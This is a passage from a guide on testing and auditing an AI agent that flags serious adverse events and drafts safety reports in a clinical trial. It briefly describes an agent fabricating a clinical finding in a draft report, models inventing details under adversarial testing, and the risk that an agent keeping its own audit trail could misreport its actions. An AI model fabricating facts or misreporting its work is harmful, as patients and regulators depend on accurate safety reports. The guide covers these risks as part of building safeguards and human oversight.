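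The review *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a prospective study with results close to this example. A language model had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, but a precision of only about 15%. Those figures would fit if roughly one hospital encounter in ninety involved an event.

A single overall score would hide all this. The agent in the table classifies 90.1% of the notes correctly, while a program that never flagged anything would get 98% right and miss every serious event. Many studies report the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision into one number between 0 and 1. The agent's F1 is 0.28. CIOMS points out that F1 gives equal weight to false alarms and misses, and in a trial a miss is far worse.

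False alarms still matter, because people who get too many of them stop looking carefully. In the Boston study, research staff took a median of about four minutes to check a note with the agent's help and seven minutes without it. At those speeds, checking 1,170 flags with the agent's help would take about 79 hours, while reading all 10,000 notes without it would take almost 1,190 hours. The staff were grading six conditions in each note, so a sponsor's times will differ, but an agent whose flags are mostly wrong can still save a lot of work.

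The sponsor should set separate limits on missed events and false alarms, and require the agent to meet both. For example, the sponsor might require the agent to detect at least 95% of all serious events and every fatal or life-threatening one. The limit on false alarms could be the number the investigator's staff can check properly in a day. The FDA says the criteria should be stricter for high-risk models.

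### How many events the test needs

An agent that finds all 20 serious events in a test has a measured sensitivity of 100%, but its true sensitivity could be lower. An agent that misses one event in ten would still have a 12% chance of finding all 20 (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

The same calculation gives the sample size. If the true sensitivity is *s*, the chance of finding all of *n* independent events is *s* to the power *n*. To claim a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence, the sponsor needs enough events that an agent with a sensitivity of 95% or lower would have at most a 5% chance of finding them all. At 95% sensitivity, that chance is 5.1% with 58 events and 4.8% with 59, so 59 events with no misses support the claim. A claim of at least 99% needs 299 events with no misses.

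If about 2% of notes describe a serious event, a random sample would need about 2,950 notes to yield 59 events and 14,950 to yield 299. The events also have to be separate. Nine notes about one woman's liver failure count as one event, because an agent that detects it in one note will probably detect it in the others.

A good agent can easily fail a test that uses the minimum number of events. An agent with a true sensitivity of 99% would have only a 55% chance of finding all 59. A sponsor can reduce this risk by using more events and allowing a few misses. A test of 93 events with one miss, or 124 with two, supports the same 95% claim. With 200 events, the agent could miss at most four. The agent in the table missed ten, so its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 91% to 97%. The FDA asks for confidence intervals on all performance estimates, which would show this range.

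### Finding events in hospital notes

Most published tests of this task use routine hospital records. Bejan and colleagues found no earlier study of immune-related events that used trial data, and they included trial data in their own. These events occur when a cancer immunotherapy causes the immune system to attack healthy organs, such as the liver or lungs. The researchers ran three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) on the records of 442 patients and compared the results with clinicians' labels.

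| Records | Patients | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt, all types of note | 100 | 57% | 97% | 42% |
| University of California, San Francisco, hospital admissions | 70 | 86% | 92% | 41% |
| Seven Roche trials, one narrative per patient | 272 | 92% | 96% | 41% |

More than half of the events the models reported were false positives, which the researchers concluded was too many for use in patient care. However, 71% of the false positives they reviewed involved a real event that the note attributed to something other than the immunotherapy or gave no cause for. In a trial, an adverse event counts whatever its cause, so many of these would have been correct flags for the investigator. Another 17% were errors by any standard, such as treating a warning about possible hepatitis as a diagnosis.

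The low sensitivity at Vanderbilt partly results from how the researchers combined the notes. Patients had an average of 264 notes each, and the researchers counted an event only if enough notes mentioned it, which meant at least 18 for GPT-4o. That is reasonable when studying old records, but an investigator in a live trial cannot wait for 18 notes about a failing liver. The researchers also chose the minimum that gave the best F1 on the same patients, so F1 would probably be lower on new patients. In the Roche data one mention was enough, but sponsor staff who already knew of the event wrote those narratives, so the high score there is little evidence that an agent would find the Saturday note.

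Some of the misses are worryingly similar to the liver-failure case. For example, the models did not recognise "liver inflammation" as hepatitis because the instructions had not listed that phrase.

The Boston study comes closer to the agent described here. Gallifant and colleagues built a system around GPT-4.1-mini that detects six immune-related conditions, grades their severity, and records whether the doctor blamed the drug. On 263 notes, it had an F1 of 0.92 for detecting current events and 0.96 for hepatitis. It scored only 0.66 for the exact severity grade, with most errors in the middle grades. One difficult example is a hospital patient with an underactive thyroid, because the system has to work out whether the thyroid condition caused or prolonged the stay. An agent that decides whether an event is serious would face the same problem.

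The researchers also tested a plain keyword search with 779 terms, which detected events about as well as some of the language models. A sponsor should include such a search in its own test, because an expensive agent that performs no better is hard to justify.

### Extracting the facts and writing the narrative

Performance at extracting case data varies greatly between fields. Ball and Dal Pan (2022), in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*, cite a study of older software in which F1 ranged from 0.36 for the sentence describing the event to 0.91 for the reporter's occupation. An average over all fields would have hidden this range. Guillot, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting adverse event nature, severity, timelines and resulting interventions from clinical notes*, separated those four kinds of information when they compared GPT-4 with two human evaluators. A sponsor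 could also test each field separately and set the strictest error limits where a mistake would change the report. For example, if the agent gets the date of onset wrong, it may check the event against the wrong version of the reference safety information.

Narratives are harder to mark because there are many acceptable ways to write one. CIOMS lists several methods, including automatic scores for how closely a text matches a reference version. Those scores can miss a critical error, such as reporting the woman's hepatitis tests as positive when they were negative, because nearly every other word still matches. A checklist would work better. The clinicians would list the facts the narrative must contain, such as when she started the tablet, her bilirubin values, the virus tests and any paracetamol use, and reviewers would mark each as right, wrong or missing. They would also mark every statement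 in the draft that has no source in the record.

Little published evidence can substitute for a sponsor's own testing. The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (2026) found only six studies in total on documentation support, guardrails and similar infrastructure, and many of those focused more on workflow than on performance on a particular task.

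### Judging causality

Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, divided causality assessment among four agents. One searched the literature, one checked the drug's label, one looked for objective evidence, and one weighed the case. The system used the Naranjo scale, a set of ten questions whose total score rates a drug's role in an event as doubtful, possible, probable or definite. It was tested on 215 FDA reports on marketed drugs, which contained 1,562 drug-event pairs. Its final category matched the human experts' for 79.4% of the pairs. In an earlier study with a single model and different cases, the highest agreement was 72%.

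The system was weakest on whether something other than the drug could have caused the event, which is the most important question for the woman with liver failure. It agreed with the experts 85.4% of the time, but chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore only 0.27. The system still passed easily because the researchers had set the minimum agreement for this question at 60% before the test. Setting a minimum in advance prevents a sponsor from changing it later, but doesn't ensure that it is demanding.

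The junior assessor who scored the cases for the reference standard also turned the agents' reasoning into scores, so the two sets of scores were not independent. The four categories also do not match the legal test in a trial. If the agent rates a case "possible" and the physician rates it "probable", the sponsor still reports it to the regulator. A disagreement between "doubtful" and "possible" could determine whether the sponsor reports the case at all, so a sponsor should count those disagreements separately.

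The FDA has been sceptical about AI in this area. Ball and Dal Pan, both FDA officials, wrote in 2022 that the algorithms of the time needed a human in the loop, citing F1 scores of 0.76 to 0.79 for judging seriousness and 0.71 for causality. A later FDA page about its meeting programme for drug safety technology said that AI could not match the nuanced judgement of a human expert. Both statements describe earlier systems, and language models have since become much better at finding events and somewhat better at judging causes. The studies above did not use the strongest models available in late 2026, so their scores probably understate what a current agent can do. But none of them tested an agent that decided real trial cases by itself, so they do not show that it would be safe to remove the physician.

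### Invented details, omissions and unstable answers

A language model can add a detail that appears nowhere in the record. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (2026) cites research in which models invented clinical details in 50–82% of cases when testers tried to make them do so. Ordinary notes would lead to invented details less often, but they do contain copied errors and mention tests that a doctor ordered but nobody carried out. A sponsor can put a few of these flaws in the records used for testing and see whether the agent builds on them.

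*Confident but unsupported* (2026), an audit of language models on liver injury caused by drugs, describes subtler errors, such as citing genuine records but overstating what they show, or treating missing evidence as reassuring. In the invented case, the agent might find no virus tests in the file and write that the hospital had ruled out viral hepatitis. The sponsor should test for this by removing a result from some records and checking that the draft describes that result as missing.

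Gallifant and colleagues designed their system to copy the exact phrase that supports each finding. Ordinary software can then check that the phrase occurs in the note, which catches many fabricated findings. This check can't detect omissions, because the agent supplies no phrase for a fact it left out. The sponsor needs the clinicians' checklist to find those.

The same model can also give different answers to the same note. The Boston system ran its detection and grading steps three times and used another model to settle disagreements. With a single run, the F1 for detection fell from 0.92 to 0.78. Repeated runs help less when errors are consistent, as they often are. A majority vote of three runs would raise a sensitivity of 95% to more than 99% if errors were purely random, but an agent that never recognises "liver inflammation" will miss it every time. Setting a model's "temperature"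 to zero reduces the randomness but does not make the answers right. The sponsor should run the full test several times and report the worst result as well as the average.

Some guardrails have weaker evidence. Lopez and colleagues gave their system similar cases that experts had already scored, and agreement on other possible causes rose from 65% to 83%. They measured this on 60 pairings they had picked because the first answers disagreed with the experts. Almost any change, even a random one, will tend to improve answers chosen for being wrong. They also could not confirm that the saved scores were the system's original output. A sponsor should test a guardrail on all its cases, using the model it plans to deploy, and count the correct answers that the guardrail makes wrong.

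### Rare events, other languages and patient groups

A perfect score on a rare event may mean very little. The models tested on the Vanderbilt records had an F1 of 1.0 for blood disorders, but only one of the 100 patients had such a disorder. By the calculation above, finding the only event supports a sensitivity of at least 5%. For events too rare to collect, clinicians could write realistic fictional notes. These are useful for exposing weaknesses, but the sponsor should not count them towards the 59.

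The clinical notes in the Vanderbilt and Boston studies all came from American hospitals, so neither study shows how the agent will handle notes from Spain. The sponsor needs to test it on real Spanish notes, with their local abbreviations, because translated English notes would be too tidy. A high overall sensitivity can hide poor performance on the Spanish notes. If an agent found 177 of 180 events in the English notes but only 13 of 20 in the Spanish ones, its overall sensitivity would still be 95%.

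The same can happen with groups of patients. At Vanderbilt, 95 of the 100 patients were white, and Bejan and colleagues say they did not examine whether the models worked equally well for everyone. This matters in a psoriasis trial because rashes and jaundice can be harder to see on dark skin, and doctors may describe them less clearly. To claim 95% sensitivity for any group or language, the sponsor needs at least 59 events from it. If the sponsor can't get that many, it should say so and have people read those notes in full.

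### Testing the whole chain

Small errors add up when one task feeds the next. Suppose the agent finds 95% of serious events, proposes the right medical term for 95% of those, and drafts 95% of the remaining reports correctly. If the errors are unrelated and nobody catches them, about 171 of 200 serious events end up in a correct report.

The test has to cover what the agent does as well as what it writes. Staff could put a test event into the system late on a Saturday and time how long it takes to reach someone on duty. They could instruct the agent to open another patient's record or submit a report, and check that the access controls stop it. They should also file one patient's blood results under another's name to see whether the agent notices. *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites a study in which six language models used tools to read health records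 1.2 million times and often failed to notice that the patient's identity did not match.

The FDA wants the model tested together with the people who use it, because they are part of the process too. Ball and Dal Pan propose that people and the model together should perform at least as well as people did alone. The Boston researchers compared the two in a randomised crossover study, in which 17 research staff labelled 20 notes, some with the agent's help and some without. The agent cut the median time per note by 43.5%. Staff graded all six conditions correctly in 25.9% of the notes with help and 19.4% without.

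Staff also agreed with each other far more when they saw the agent's suggestions, with their agreement score on severity rising from between 0.22 and 0.51 to more than 0.8. Gallifant and colleagues think this was probably because staff anchored on the same suggestions, but could not tell how much of the increase was due to complacency. If a suggestion is wrong, people who rely on it will agree on the wrong answer. The notes also came from the earlier test set, on which the agent had done well. A sponsor should include some drafts with deliberate errors in its test and count how many the safety physician catches.

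### Running silently beside the existing process

In the last stage before live use, the agent reads real notes as they arrive and saves its output where the investigator and safety physician cannot see it. They continue to work as before, and the sponsor then compares their findings with the agent's.

Gallifant and colleagues tested their system this way on 884 new notes over three months in 2025. Performance fell, with F1 scores of 0.72 to 0.79, and the system's severity grades matched the human reviewer's in 62% of notes. The F1 scores combine several kinds of label and aren't directly comparable with the earlier 0.92, but the researchers regard the drop as real. They attribute it to new note templates, different writing habits and a wider range of cases. The test took place within the same health system, so performance could fall further in a move from Boston to Ohio or Spain.

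If an agent being tested silently in a live trial finds a liver failure that everyone else has missed, the sponsor cannot withhold that finding until the test is over. A clinician who is not otherwise involved in the test should check every day for events that only the agent flagged and tell the investigator about any that are real. The sponsor would still count these as events that the existing process missed. It should also have someone read a random sample of the notes that neither the agent nor the staff flagged, because comparing their flags cannot reveal an event that both overlooked.

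A silent run is usually too short to measure sensitivity. If 2% of notes describe a serious event, 884 notes would contain about 18, and even finding all 18 would support a claim of only about 85% sensitivity. The run is better at revealing practical faults, such as missing blood results, late alerts or a site whose notes the agent cannot read. A sponsor with several similar trials could pool their silent runs to collect more events, as long as they all use the same version of the agent and the same instructions.

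## Audit trails and records an inspector can follow

Once the agent handles live cases, the sponsor must be able to show what happened in each one. An inspector might ask about the woman's liver failure two years later, after the safety physician has changed jobs and the supplier has withdrawn the model. The inspector will need to establish what the agent read, what it did, what people changed and what the regulators received. The finished safety report shows only what the regulators received. Test results can't establish what the agent did that Saturday night, because they show only how it usually performs.

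An inspector has to find most of the answers in the audit trail, the secure, time-stamped record of who or what created, changed or deleted data, when, and, where required, why. The main documents on audit trails set no specific rules for AI agents, so a sponsor has to work from their general provisions for computer systems.

### The requirements and their legal force

Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations is binding law in the United States. It covers the electronic records that the FDA's other rules require companies to keep or submit. Section 11.10, in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, contains the provisions that matter most for an agent:

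- Paragraph (b) requires the ability to produce accurate and complete copies, in both human-readable and electronic form, for the FDA to inspect.
- Paragraph (d) limits access to authorised individuals, and paragraph (g) requires checks that each user has authority for the operation at hand.
- Paragraph (e) requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that "independently record" when operators create, modify or delete records. A change must not obscure the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself.

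The safer reading of "independently" is that the software around the model should log each action automatically, and that the agent should have no permission to edit the log. If the agent wrote its own audit trail, it could misreport an action there just as it could in a draft.

In 2003 the FDA announced that it would use discretion in enforcing some of Part 11, including the rule on audit trails. The FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) repeats this in question 12, but adds that companies must still comply with the underlying rules that require the records. That discretion would therefore do little to protect a sponsor that couldn't show how it handled a fatal case.

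The 2024 document is guidance written as questions and answers. An audit trail should contain the date and time of each change, the user's identity and role, the old and new values, and the reason if applicable (question 12). It covers deliberate actions such as saving or submitting, but not individual keystrokes (question 13). The FDA does not intend to assess whether a hospital's own medical records system complies with Part 11, and starts assessing compliance when the data enter the sponsor's data-capture system (question 1). Part 11 also applies to the required records from the Spanish site, because the trial runs under an IND (question 2).

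E6(R3) is the current version of ICH's guideline on good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials. Section 4.2.2 of EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) covers metadata, the information needed to understand a piece of data, such as who entered it and when. Systems should record "workflow actions" as well as changes to data, and nobody should disable the audit trail. ICH revised its definition of an audit trail for this version (Bregnhoj, 2025) to cover actions whether "manual or automated", which fits an agent better than Part 11's "operator entries".

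EMA's *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023) gives the most detail. Section 2 includes AI in the guideline's scope, including AI used to code events or handle queries, but leaves any AI-specific requirements to a possible future annex. In February 2026, EMA was still preparing guidance on AI in clinical development, starting with a concept paper, and a separate question-and-answer document on AI in drug safety (EMA, 2026).

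| Document | Status | Main provisions for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Part 11 | Binding in the United States, with some enforcement discretion | Section 11.10(b), (d), (e) and (g) |
| FDA questions and answers | Final guidance since October 2024, not binding | Questions 1, 5, 11–13 and 20 |
| E6(R3), principles and Annex 1 | In effect in the EU since 23 July 2025; final but non-binding FDA guidance since September 2025 | Sections 4.2.2–4.2.4 and 4.3.8, Appendix C |
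| EMA guideline on computerised systems | In effect in the EU since September 2023 | Sections 4.5, 4.7, 6.2, 6.11 and 6.12, Annex 3 |

Annex 2 of E6(R3), whose scope includes trials that use data from routine hospital records, takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. The United Kingdom already requires sponsors to describe their use of AI and machine learning in the dossier they prepare before a good clinical practice inspection, according to Citeline's *AI/ML In Clinical Trials*.

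### Which identity the agent acts under

An agent should have its own accounts, one at the hospital and one at the sponsor, each with a named person responsible for it. Letting the agent use the safety physician's login is the easiest way to connect it to a safety database, but the audit trail would then attribute the agent's work to her, and no inspector could tell her work from the agent's. The EMA guideline calls shared accounts unacceptable (section A3.5). It also requires that every account have a named owner and that people be able to tell human accounts from machine accounts (section A3.6).

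The American wording is less clear. Question 12 of the FDA document refers to "the individuals making the changes", which suggests a human. But under question 20, which is mainly about wearable sensors and similar devices, a computer system can be a "data originator", and the sponsor should keep a list of authorised originators. Putting both agent accounts on that list seems a reasonable way to satisfy both passages.

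For every output, the log needs to record the model version and the version of the agent's instructions as well as the account name, because the supplier can replace the model without changing the account name. If a physician asks the agent to rewrite a paragraph, the log should name her as the person who gave the instruction and the agent as the author of the text.

Attribution also affects how the agent presents its suggestions. Section 4.7 of the EMA guideline advises against filling in data fields automatically, unless the system derives the value from data already entered and nobody can edit that value. An agent that filled in the investigator's form for her to check would go against this advice. The agent could instead show its suggestion beside an empty field, so that she makes the entry herself.

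### Whether a generated explanation is a reason

If the agent changes the date of onset in its draft from 18 to 17 October and writes "corrected for consistency", the log's reason field is filled in, but an inspector still can't tell whether the change was right. Section 4.2.4 of EMA's E6(R3) text allows a computer system to make a correction, provided the log attributes the correction to that system and source records from around the time of the original entry support it.

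A better reason for the change would be "emergency note, version 1, dates jaundice to 17 October", with a link to the note. Anyone can check that, whether a person or a model wrote it. The agent should not correct the investigator's data without her authorisation, because section 6.1.4 of the EMA guideline bars the sponsor from making such changes, automatically or manually.

### Events the agent reads and dismisses

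Most audit trails add an entry only when a record changes. If the agent reads a note and flags nothing, an ordinary audit trail will have no entry for that review, even if the agent missed a case of liver failure.

E6(R3)'s reference to workflow actions supports logging these decisions, although it doesn't mention them specifically. For every note, the log could hold one line with the document number and version, the time, the model and instruction versions, and the result, including "no event found". In the earlier test example, the agent left 8,830 of 10,000 notes unflagged, and that many short entries take up very little storage. If doctors later learn that the tablet can damage the liver, the sponsor can ask the hospital to review the notes the agent dismissed.

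The log also has to show when documents don't reach the agent. If the connection to the hospital's laboratory fails for a weekend, the agent cannot log results it hasn't received. Comparing the number of documents the hospital saved each day with the number the agent opened would expose the failure.

### Drafts and other intermediate outputs

An agent produces a lot of text that nobody sends anywhere, such as search terms, notes to itself and rejected drafts. None of the four documents specifies which of these are records. Appendix C of EMA's E6(R3) text comes closest. Its essential records include any data and metadata needed to evaluate how the sponsor conducted the trial, and documents about the oversight of participants' safety.

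A workable rule is to keep any output that could have influenced a person's decision, a later step or the final report. This includes the first draft, which the physician read, and the retrieved passages, which the agent used to write it. If the agent reads each note three times, as the Boston system did, the sponsor should keep all three answers, because an inspector can see from a two-to-one vote that the case was doubtful. The sponsor can discard routine technical data, such as the timing of each word the model generated.

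### A model log for the liver-failure case

The log below is an invented example that follows the case from the hospital to the regulators. The hospital would keep the entries made at the site, and the sponsor would keep the rest. The table uses Ohio time for readability.

| Time | Account | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sat 17 Oct, 22:58 | Agent, site account | Opens emergency note, version 1, and blood results from 21:40. Stores each document's number and fingerprint. |
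| 22:58 | Logging software | Records model name and version, instruction version 14, settings and available tools. |
| 22:59 | Agent, site account | Output: "Possible serious adverse event: liver failure." Copies the supporting phrase "jaundiced and confused". All three runs agree. |
| 23:00 | Agent, site account | Tool call: sends an alert to the investigator and her weekend colleague. Both phones confirm delivery. |
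| Sun 18 Oct, 08:15 | Agent, site account | Opens version 2 of the note, which adds a week of paracetamol use. Output: alert unchanged. |
| Mon 19 Oct, 09:00 | Investigator | Opens the alert and version 2 of the note. |
| 14:20 | Investigator | Sends the form to the sponsor: serious, life-threatening, reasonable possibility that the tablet caused it. |
| 14:24 | Logging software | Records model name and version, instruction version 9, settings and available tools for the sponsor's agent. |
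| 14:25 | Agent, sponsor account | Retrieves the form, a redacted copy of the note, the protocol's list of endpoints, and the reference safety information in force on 17 October. Stores the passages, the search terms and two earlier safety reports. |
| 14:31 | Agent, sponsor account | Saves draft 1, which proposes the term "hepatic enzyme increased" and includes the statement "viral hepatitis excluded". |
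| 14:32 | Agent, sponsor account | Tool call: sends the approved question about virus tests to the investigator. |
| Tue 20 Oct, 10:15 | Investigator | Replies: "Tests pending." |
| Thu 22 Oct, 11:05 | Safety physician | Opens draft 1, the note and the reply. |
| 11:20 | Safety physician | Changes the term to "acute hepatic failure". Reason: diagnosis in the note. |
| 11:24 | Safety physician | Changes "viral hepatitis excluded" to "virus tests pending". Reason: investigator's reply. |
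| 11:40 | Safety physician | Decides that the case qualifies and approves draft 2. |
| 15:10 | Unblinded safety colleague | Breaks the blind for this participant and adds her treatment to the file. Only the restricted log shows the treatment. |
| 15:30 | Named submitter | Sends the files to AEMS and the EU database. Stores exact copies and their fingerprints. |
| 15:52 | Logging software | Stores both delivery receipts and, when they arrive, the messages that accept or reject the files. |

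A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches, so an inspector can check that the stored note is the one the agent read. The version number shows which version of the note that was. On Saturday night the agent read version 1, which didn't mention paracetamol. Without the version number, the agent would appear to have overlooked it.

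The stored passages help explain the mistakes in draft 1. The documents the agent retrieved contained no virus results, so it must have made up the statement that the hospital had excluded viral hepatitis. If the log had contained another patient's negative tests, the sponsor would have had to look for a fault in how the agent retrieves documents.

The log also records an embarrassing delay for the site. Nobody opened the alert for 34 hours after it went out at 23:00 on Saturday. The investigator and the sponsor can at least use the exact times to discuss with a regulator when the investigator gained "knowledge" of the event, and they now have a reason to fix the weekend cover.

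Section 4.2.2 of EMA's E6(R3) text calls for unambiguous dates and times, and gives coordinated universal time (UTC) as an example. The alert went out at 03:00 on Sunday in UTC, so software that counts calendar days from the UTC date could set a deadline a day late.

The audit trail needs more than one entry for each submission, because a delivery receipt shows only that the file arrived. The regulator's database may still reject it, for example because a required field is empty. An inspector should be able to match the approved draft to the submitted file, and that file to the regulator's acceptance message.

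### When the model cannot repeat its answer

An inspector can establish what a physician saw in 2026 only from the saved input and output. Running the case again in 2028 wouldn't be enough because a language model, unlike a calculator, may give a different answer to the same input, as the repeated runs in the Boston study showed. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model by then, or the documents the agent searches may have changed.

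Under the joint EMA and FDA principles, companies should document data sources, processing steps and analytical decisions in a "traceable, and verifiable" way. Section 11.10 requires accurate copies of records. Neither requires a model to give identical answers on request, so a sponsor can meet both standards even with a commercial model it cannot keep.

Saved inputs also let the sponsor estimate how often the model makes a particular error. The sponsor could run the liver-failure case 100 times, on the same model if it is still available, and count how many drafts state that the hospital had excluded viral hepatitis. If 40 drafts do, the sponsor should look for the same error in other cases. The error was probably rare if only one does, although a different model version could give a different count.

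### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

If an inspector asked the agent why it proposed "hepatic enzyme increased", it would probably give a clear and plausible reason, perhaps that the blood results were the most specific finding in the file, but that reason may not describe the calculation that led to the term. A language model generates an explanation in the same way as any other text, by producing words that fit what came before. An explanation written months later is even less reliable, because the model retains nothing from the original run and works only from the text the inspector supplies.

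Some models write out reasoning before they answer, and that text can affect the answer. The account is incomplete because the text can omit something that influenced the answer, and some suppliers release only a summary. The sponsor should keep whatever reasoning text it receives because it may point to a problem, such as a mention of a document that the agent never opened. The log should label this text as model output and keep it separate from the actions that the software recorded.

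In *The FDA Asked How to Evaluate AI in Clinical Trials*, an opinion piece based on a comment to the FDA, loopworksystem (2026) objects that the model that writes a summary also supplies the citations and confidence score meant to verify it. The objection is fair for confidence scores but weaker for citations, because ordinary software can check them against the source note.

Changing the input is a better way to find out what influenced an answer. The piece suggests borrowing a method from drug safety, where doctors stop a drug to see whether the reaction goes away and restart it to see whether it returns. It applies this to human reviewers by removing the AI summary and seeing whether their conclusions change. The sponsor could test the agent the same way. If the agent usually proposes "acute hepatic failure" when staff remove the blood results from the saved input, and returns to "hepatic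 enzyme increased" when they put them back, the results probably influenced the term. Each version needs many runs, because one run of each could differ by chance.

The same author points out that a logged approval looks the same whether the reviewer checked the source or accepted the AI's version without checking. The model log helps a little because it records that the physician opened the note before she edited the draft, but it can't show how carefully she read it.

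### How long to keep the log, and in what form

In the United States, section 312.57 requires a sponsor to keep trial records for two years after the FDA approves the drug. If the FDA doesn't approve it, the sponsor must keep them until two years after it has stopped supplying the drug for trials and told the agency. The EU trial regulation requires sponsors and investigators to keep the trial master file, the main collection of essential documents, for at least 25 years after the trial ends. *EMA publishes guideline on computerized systems and electronic data in clinical trials*, by the consultancy PQE Group, applies the 25-year period to the trial database as well. Since the psoriasis trial has a site in Spain, its sponsor should plan for 25 years.

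Few software companies can promise to run the same product for that long, so the sponsor needs its own copy of the log in a format that other software can open. An AI supplier may delete customers' inputs and outputs within weeks. The sponsor should therefore save them as the agent works, not request them when an inspection begins.

The FDA recommends a searchable and sortable format for audit trails but accepts static files such as PDFs if that format isn't practical. The EMA is stricter and considers static copies of dynamic data inadequate (section 6.12 of its guideline). A file that keeps the links between a draft, its sources and later edits would satisfy both agencies.

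The sponsor also must not have sole control of the investigator's data. Under section 6.6 of the EMA guideline, the investigator needs an independent copy, which protects against undetectable changes. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* adds that investigators must keep access to both data and metadata after the database closes down. These requirements give the hospital at the Ohio site another reason to hold its own part of the log.

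### Keeping patients' details out of the log

A thorough log can become a second copy of the patient's medical record, with weaker protection. The hospital can reduce this risk by storing document numbers, versions and hashes, along with only the phrases that supported a flag. That works only if its records system keeps old versions of every note. Since the FDA doesn't assess hospital systems under Part 11, the sponsor has to check whether the system does this when it selects the site. If the system doesn't keep old versions, the hospital needs to save the full text of what the agent read.

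The agent might mistakenly copy the woman's name into the sponsor's log. Section 4.2.2 of EMA's E6(R3) text allows changes to an audit trail in rare cases like this, provided the sponsor logs and justifies the change. The sponsor could replace the name with her participant code and record who did so and why, without repeating the name.

For the Spanish site, the sponsor also has to follow the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. If the agent sends a Spanish note to a model in an American data centre, it transfers personal data outside the EU, which needs a legal basis. According to section 4.9 of the EMA guideline, the legal basis can be a European Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately, suitable safeguards such as contract terms, or an exception for specific situations. The sponsor should tell participants that they cannot require it to erase their trial data,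 since gaps could distort the safety results.

The log can also unblind people who read it, so the model log keeps the woman's treatment in a restricted section. The FDA recommends recording who opened any files containing such information, and when.

### Reviewing the log

Regulators don't expect anyone to read every audit trail entry. Reading one entry for each of 10,000 notes, at one minute per entry, would take about 167 hours. Section 6.2.2 of the EMA guideline calls for ongoing review focused on critical data and allows software to help. The FDA leaves decisions about review to the sponsor's risk assessment.

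Ordinary software can instead produce a short list of entries that need attention:

- alerts that nobody opened within two hours;
- notes that the hospital saved but the agent never read;
- notes on which the agent's three runs disagreed;
- drafts that the physician approved without opening the source note;
- actions that the access controls blocked;
- reports with no message of acceptance from the regulator.

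Someone has to check for unopened alerts, unread notes and missing acceptance messages every day, including weekends, because a patient or a deadline may be at risk. The other checks on the list can probably wait for a weekly review. A reviewer should also read the full log for every fatal or life-threatening case and for a few random ones, including notes that the agent dismissed, because the list can only catch problems that somebody thought of in advance. The reviewer should not be the physician who approved the drafts, and should be able to understand the entries without a programmer's help.

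Before an inspection, the sponsor can test the log by asking a colleague who didn't work on the liver-failure case to work out what happened from the log and stored documents alone. If she can't find which version of the note the agent read, or who removed the claim about viral hepatitis, the sponsor should fix the log while the people involved still remember the case.

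## Clinical review and signature before a report is sent

In the model log, the safety physician corrects the agent's draft on Thursday, decides that the case qualifies and approves the draft, and a colleague sends the file. The law requires the sponsor to make certain judgements, but it leaves more freedom over who makes them, and who signs, than many sponsors would assume from standard practice.

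### Who must make each decision

| Decision | United States | European Union | Common practice, which neither law prescribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriousness | The view of either the investigator or the sponsor is enough | The investigator reports serious events to the sponsor | The safety physician checks the investigator's answer |
| Causality | The investigator assesses it; the sponsor determines whether to report | The sponsor cannot downgrade the investigator's opinion | A physician gives the sponsor's opinion |
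| Expectedness | The sponsor compares the event with the investigator's brochure | The sponsor applies its reference safety information and considers any view the investigator gives | The safety physician confirms the match |
| Unblinding | Section 312.32 has no provision on it | The sponsor breaks the blind for the affected participant only | A colleague outside the trial team does it |
| Submission | The sponsor | The sponsor | Safety staff send the file once a physician has approved it |

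Under section 312.32 (eCFR), an event counts as serious or life-threatening if it is so in the "view of either the investigator or sponsor." The investigator marked the liver failure as life-threatening, so the seven-day deadline could apply even if the safety physician thought the woman had never been close to death. An agent is neither investigator nor sponsor, so if it rates an event serious and both doctors disagree, its rating does not create a duty to report, though the sponsor should record the doctors' reasons.

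An agent can misjudge whether an event is expected if the event has been given the wrong term, even though comparing a term with a list seems easy to automate. FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2021), the draft of the guidance the agency completed in December 2025, recommends that sponsors compare the reporter's own words with the MedDRA term chosen for them. In the liver-failure case, that check would show that "hepatic enzyme increased" was the wrong term. An agent could also confuse expected events, which are on the drug's list, with anticipated events, which are likely in these patients even without the drug, as heart attacks are in people with psoriasis. Prometrika's *Final FDA Guidance Documents on Safety Reporting* describes this distinction as especially useful. If the agent marked a heart attack "expected" because it was anticipated, the case could be left out of expedited reporting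 even though the brochure doesn't mention heart attacks.

According to Prometrika, the FDA advises sponsors to break the blind before reporting a single case of this kind, and a sponsor need not report the event if the participant was taking the placebo. The investigator may separately have to decide whether to unblind. *Annex III Safety Reporting*, part of the European trial regulation, lets investigators unblind a participant only if her safety makes it relevant, for example because the hospital has to choose a treatment. An agent without access to the treatment allocation cannot unblind the participant for either purpose, and nothing in this case suggests it should.

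Annex I of the EU regulation (on EUR-Lex) also requires sponsors to describe in advance, in the trial protocol, their procedures for breaking treatment codes and reporting SUSARs. If an agent takes part in either procedure, the protocol seems the natural place to say so.

### When the sponsor disagrees about the cause

If the investigator suspects the tablet but the safety physician blames the week of paracetamol, in Europe the sponsor still has to report the case, with both opinions. In the United States, the sponsor's own judgment determines whether it must report. The FDA's 2021 draft contrasts the American rule with E2A, under which a case is reportable if either the investigator or the sponsor suspects the drug. Prometrika explains that the FDA relies on the sponsor because the sponsor usually holds safety data from all its trials of the drug. In this case the physician would struggle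 to justify not reporting the event, because a single case of liver injury can qualify.

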